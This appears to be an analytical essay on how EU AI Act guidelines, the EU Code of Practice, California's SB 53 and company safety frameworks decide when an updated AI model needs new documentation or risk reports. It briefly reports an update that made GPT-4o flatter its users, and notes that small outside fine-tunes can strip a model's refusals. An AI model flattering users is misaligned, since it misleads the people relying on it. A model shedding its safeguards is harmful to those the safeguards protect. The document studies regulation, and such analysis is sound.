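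Under the guidelines, two versions with different numbers are the same model if they come from one pre-training run. A new pre-training run presumably produces a new model, even if the provider keeps the old name. Customers often can't tell whether two releases share a pre-training run, because developers don't always disclose it.

The Commission chose this definition because developers distil models, compress them and merge their weights, and it is hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. The broad definition also keeps in place the provider's duties to update its documentation throughout the model's life and, if the model poses systemic risk, to assess that risk continuously. The law presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that make up training.

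A provider can contest that classification by arguing that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, but the Commission doesn't accept the argument that a classifier or other mitigation makes the model safe enough to exclude. Adding a new classifier therefore doesn't change which model it is or which class it belongs to.

The definition seems to have an odd effect on the deadline for older models. An update released in December 2026 to a model from early 2025 still counts as the 2025 model, so its provider would have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that released a newly pre-trained model on the same day would have to comply immediately.

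The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### When another company changes the model

An outside company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

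One third is a high threshold. Training computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a company that retrains a whole model would need more than a third as much data as the original training to exceed it. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the company would become a provider at about 5 trillion. If it used 10 million tokens to train the model to stop refusing requests, it would be below the limit by a factor of 500,000.

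The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third limit and describes it as primarily forward-looking. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers object that fine-tuning with far less computation has already materially changed models' capabilities. Such fine-tuning also seems able to materially change what models refuse to do. The limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant. But a company that stays far below one-third will probably assume that it isn't a provider.

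The limit also applies only to anyone other than the original developer, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. Suppose the developer of Model K and an unrelated company each train the same weights further, using half as much computation as the original training. The company becomes the provider of a new model, while the developer still has the same model, even if the two resulting files are identical.

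This makes sense as a way to assign responsibility. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large outside change would affect systemic risk. The new provider has to document only its modification, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too. However, the rule can't be used to tell whether a safety test still applies, because a small modification by an outsider can sharply lower a model's refusal rate without legally creating a new model.

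### "Substantial modification" of high-risk systems

The AI Act's term "substantial modification" belongs to a different set of rules, for high-risk AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants. It means a change after release that the provider had "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the check that a system meets the legal requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment.

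This is closer to engineering change control, because a provider can describe some changes in advance and have them assessed with the original system. The rules also cover the whole system, so a new classifier or prompt can count as a substantial modification if it affects compliance. But not every update to a chat model counts as one, and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet in December 2026.

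### The Code of Practice and its Model Reports

Providers can demonstrate compliance with the rules for general-purpose models by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In a risk assessment, "model" includes all the versions that together create the risk, among them the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few or no safeguards. In a comparison between models, "model" refers to a single version.

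Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would therefore be two versions of one model. A risk assessment that covered only Fable 5 would be incomplete, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Before releasing a model, the provider prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The report describes the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ, includes the system prompt, and justifies the decision that the risks are acceptable. Usefully, the provider also has to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

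The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The examples include:

- one of the conditions that the provider listed has occurred;
- further post-training, additional tools or more computation per answer has materially changed what the model can do or tends to do;
- people use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems;
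- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong.

The deadline for updating the report depends on what prompted the update. If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. If it learns of a problem after release, it has a reasonable amount of time to finish them. It gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, though a provider acting in good faith can delay this by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report. Each update includes a changelog, a version number and a date.

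Small changes could also add up without any one of them requiring an update. The Code limits this risk by requiring a new report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models. A provider can skip the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to things like tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every identified risk.

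To use that last exemption, the provider must show that it foresees no materially different risk scenario, that the model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and that no known difference between the two could materially increase the risk. Anthropic's arguments from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to Opus 5 have a similar structure. The reference model normally needs a full risk assessment, but one released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without it if the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Without that assessment, "no riskier than the reference" may rest on much less evidence than a reader would expect.

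Even an update that introduces a serious behavioural fault may not require a new report. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o changed the weights and made the model flatter its users. The Code requires every provider to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Flattery of individual users doesn't fit any of them well. Providers must also look for other risks, and the Code mentions public mental health as an example, but they judge for themselves whether such a risk is systemic. A provider that hadn't identified such a risk as systemic could release a similar update without a new report.

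### What the documentation form accepts for a hosted model

The Code also has a documentation form, which covers general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), the entry for the model's name includes a unique identifier and a list of its publicly available versions. Another entry, "model authenticity", is for evidence of the model's origin, such as a secure hash for downloadable files or "the URL endpoint" for a hosted model.

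A provider can therefore complete this entry with the address to which customers' software sends requests, and must give even that only "where available". The address is enough to complete the form, but not to identify the model that someone evaluated. Many providers use one address for all their models and have customers name the model in each request, so the address may not even distinguish a large model from a small one. It also stays the same when the provider introduces new weights, a new classifier or a higher reasoning setting.

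A provider could give much better evidence with little extra work, because it has the files even when its customers don't. For Model K, the entry could contain:

- the snapshot name, k-2026-09-14;
- the hash of the weights, 9f2c…a417;
- the dates on which this snapshot served customers;
- the number of the baseline record, K-001, which lists the classifiers and settings.

In an inspection, the AI Office could then compare the files on the servers with a fixed value, which it could not do with only an address.

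The authenticity entry goes only to authorities, and only if the AI Office requests it. Companies that build products on the model receive the version names but not the authenticity entry. A hospital that wants the hash would have to ask or negotiate for it separately.

The form works better as a historical record. Providers update the documentation for new versions of the same model and keep the old documents until ten years after the model's release. A provider that fine-tunes someone else's model also names the version it started from. An investigator could use these records to find out what a provider had documented two years earlier, if the listed versions are snapshots and not aliases.

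### California's "substantially modified" models

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

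California's law requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law itself sets no threshold, such as a share of training computation or a benchmark score. Readers therefore have to check the developer's own rule to find out whether new weights under an old name need a report in California.

That rule has some legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It would be easier to hold a developer to a promise to report after every round of post-training than to a promise to report after "significant" changes, so the law gives developers a reason to keep the rule vague.

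### Triggers in company frameworks

Early company frameworks set numerical thresholds for new evaluations. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of improvements. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. Such thresholds are easy to check from inside the company, but they are slow to trigger a new evaluation after a change such as a higher reasoning setting, which adds no training.

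OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on judgement. It covered new frontier models, deployment changes that made earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. These categories can include all three test changes. But OpenAI can't know that an update has brought an unexpected gain without testing it, so the rule works only if OpenAI runs at least a quick test on each update.

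Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports that cover more than one model. Its conclusions about one model can depend on results from another, and a joint report lets readers see this in one document. Joint reports also make precise names more important. If a report concludes that "our models" pose low risk, readers need a list of the versions and safeguards it covers, and need to know whether it includes a model released the following week. The EU's Code also allows a joint report, but only when readers couldn't understand the assessment of one model without the other.

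Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its commitments. The scores measure only what companies had written down, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework.

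The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a changelog or a clear reason. A claim such as "below the High threshold" should therefore include the versions of both the framework and the model, since a company could change the threshold without changing the model.

### Three changes under each set of rules

The table assumes that the original provider makes the change and that the model is large enough for the rules to apply.

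| Rules | New weights, old name | New classifier, old weights | Higher reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's guidelines: is it a new model? | No, unless there was a new pre-training run | No | No |
| EU Code: Model Report | Update before release if the change materially undermines the risk justification | Same rule; mainly matters if the classifier is weaker | Same rule; the Code names extra computation per answer as an example |
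| EU Code: documentation form | Update for the new version | Probably no update | Perhaps an update to the entry on computation per answer |
| California's SB 53 | New report if the developer's criteria make the change substantial | Probably no report | Depends on the developer's criteria |
| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | New evaluation if the gain could be significant | New evaluation if the earlier safeguards report no longer applies | New evaluation if the earlier reports no longer apply |

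None of these rules requires a new risk report for every change to the weights, classifier or reasoning effort. In nearly every case, the developer first has to judge whether the change is large enough to require one.

The EU's Code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability and for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do. Model K's estimated maximum on planning chemical attacks is 13 points below its limit, so the old justification may still hold if a higher reasoning setting adds 8 points, but a setting that adds 15 needs a new assessment before release. The developer has to do some testing to estimate the gain before it can decide that no report is necessary.

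### Reasons for broad units, and the objections

The strongest practical argument for a broad unit is that a narrow one would create much more work. If each of the ten releases behind deepseek-chat had needed a complete risk report, DeepSeek would have had to delay improvements or write reports that nobody had time to read. Samwald and colleagues therefore let providers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. The Commission says it aims to let most outside companies build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

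A broad definition of "model" also makes it harder for a provider to escape a duty by renaming its model. If every new set of weights counted as a new model, a provider might argue that an incident involved last month's model and is irrelevant to the current one.

Abraham and Bucknall proposed their disclosure triggers because current rules often leave words like "material" and "substantial" undefined. This criticism applies to both SB 53 and the Code. The Code's examples help, but two careful providers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same update.

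Abraham and Bucknall also argue that the rules mostly apply to the model, while many changes happen in the prompts, classifiers and routing around it. This is true of the Commission's definition and the documentation form, but less so of the Code's safety chapter. That chapter covers tools, computation per answer and the software around the model, so a provider that weakened its classifier would struggle to explain why its old report still held. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard to be well beyond current industry practice.

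Ristea and Mavroudis raise the more basic problem that regulators require providers to document, audit and certify systems as if their names were stable, when the names of hosted models are not. The Commission could reply that its definition is meant to assign duties, not to identify what someone tested. That is a good answer, but test results then need their own identifier, which an endpoint address does not provide.

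It would therefore be better to keep the broad definition of a model for assigning duties and add a narrow one for reporting evidence. The provider would remain responsible for the whole model from pre-training to retirement, and each test result would include the snapshot's name and baseline record number. In the US, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the standards agency NIST already recommends documenting test sets, metrics and testing tools, which belong in the same record.

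Providers could include all of this in the Model Report, which already describes the versions on the market and compares their scores. But they only have to publish a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. So the AI Office may be able to match a result to a version when the public can't. Adding the identifiers to the public summary would take a few lines and wouldn't reveal how any safeguard works.
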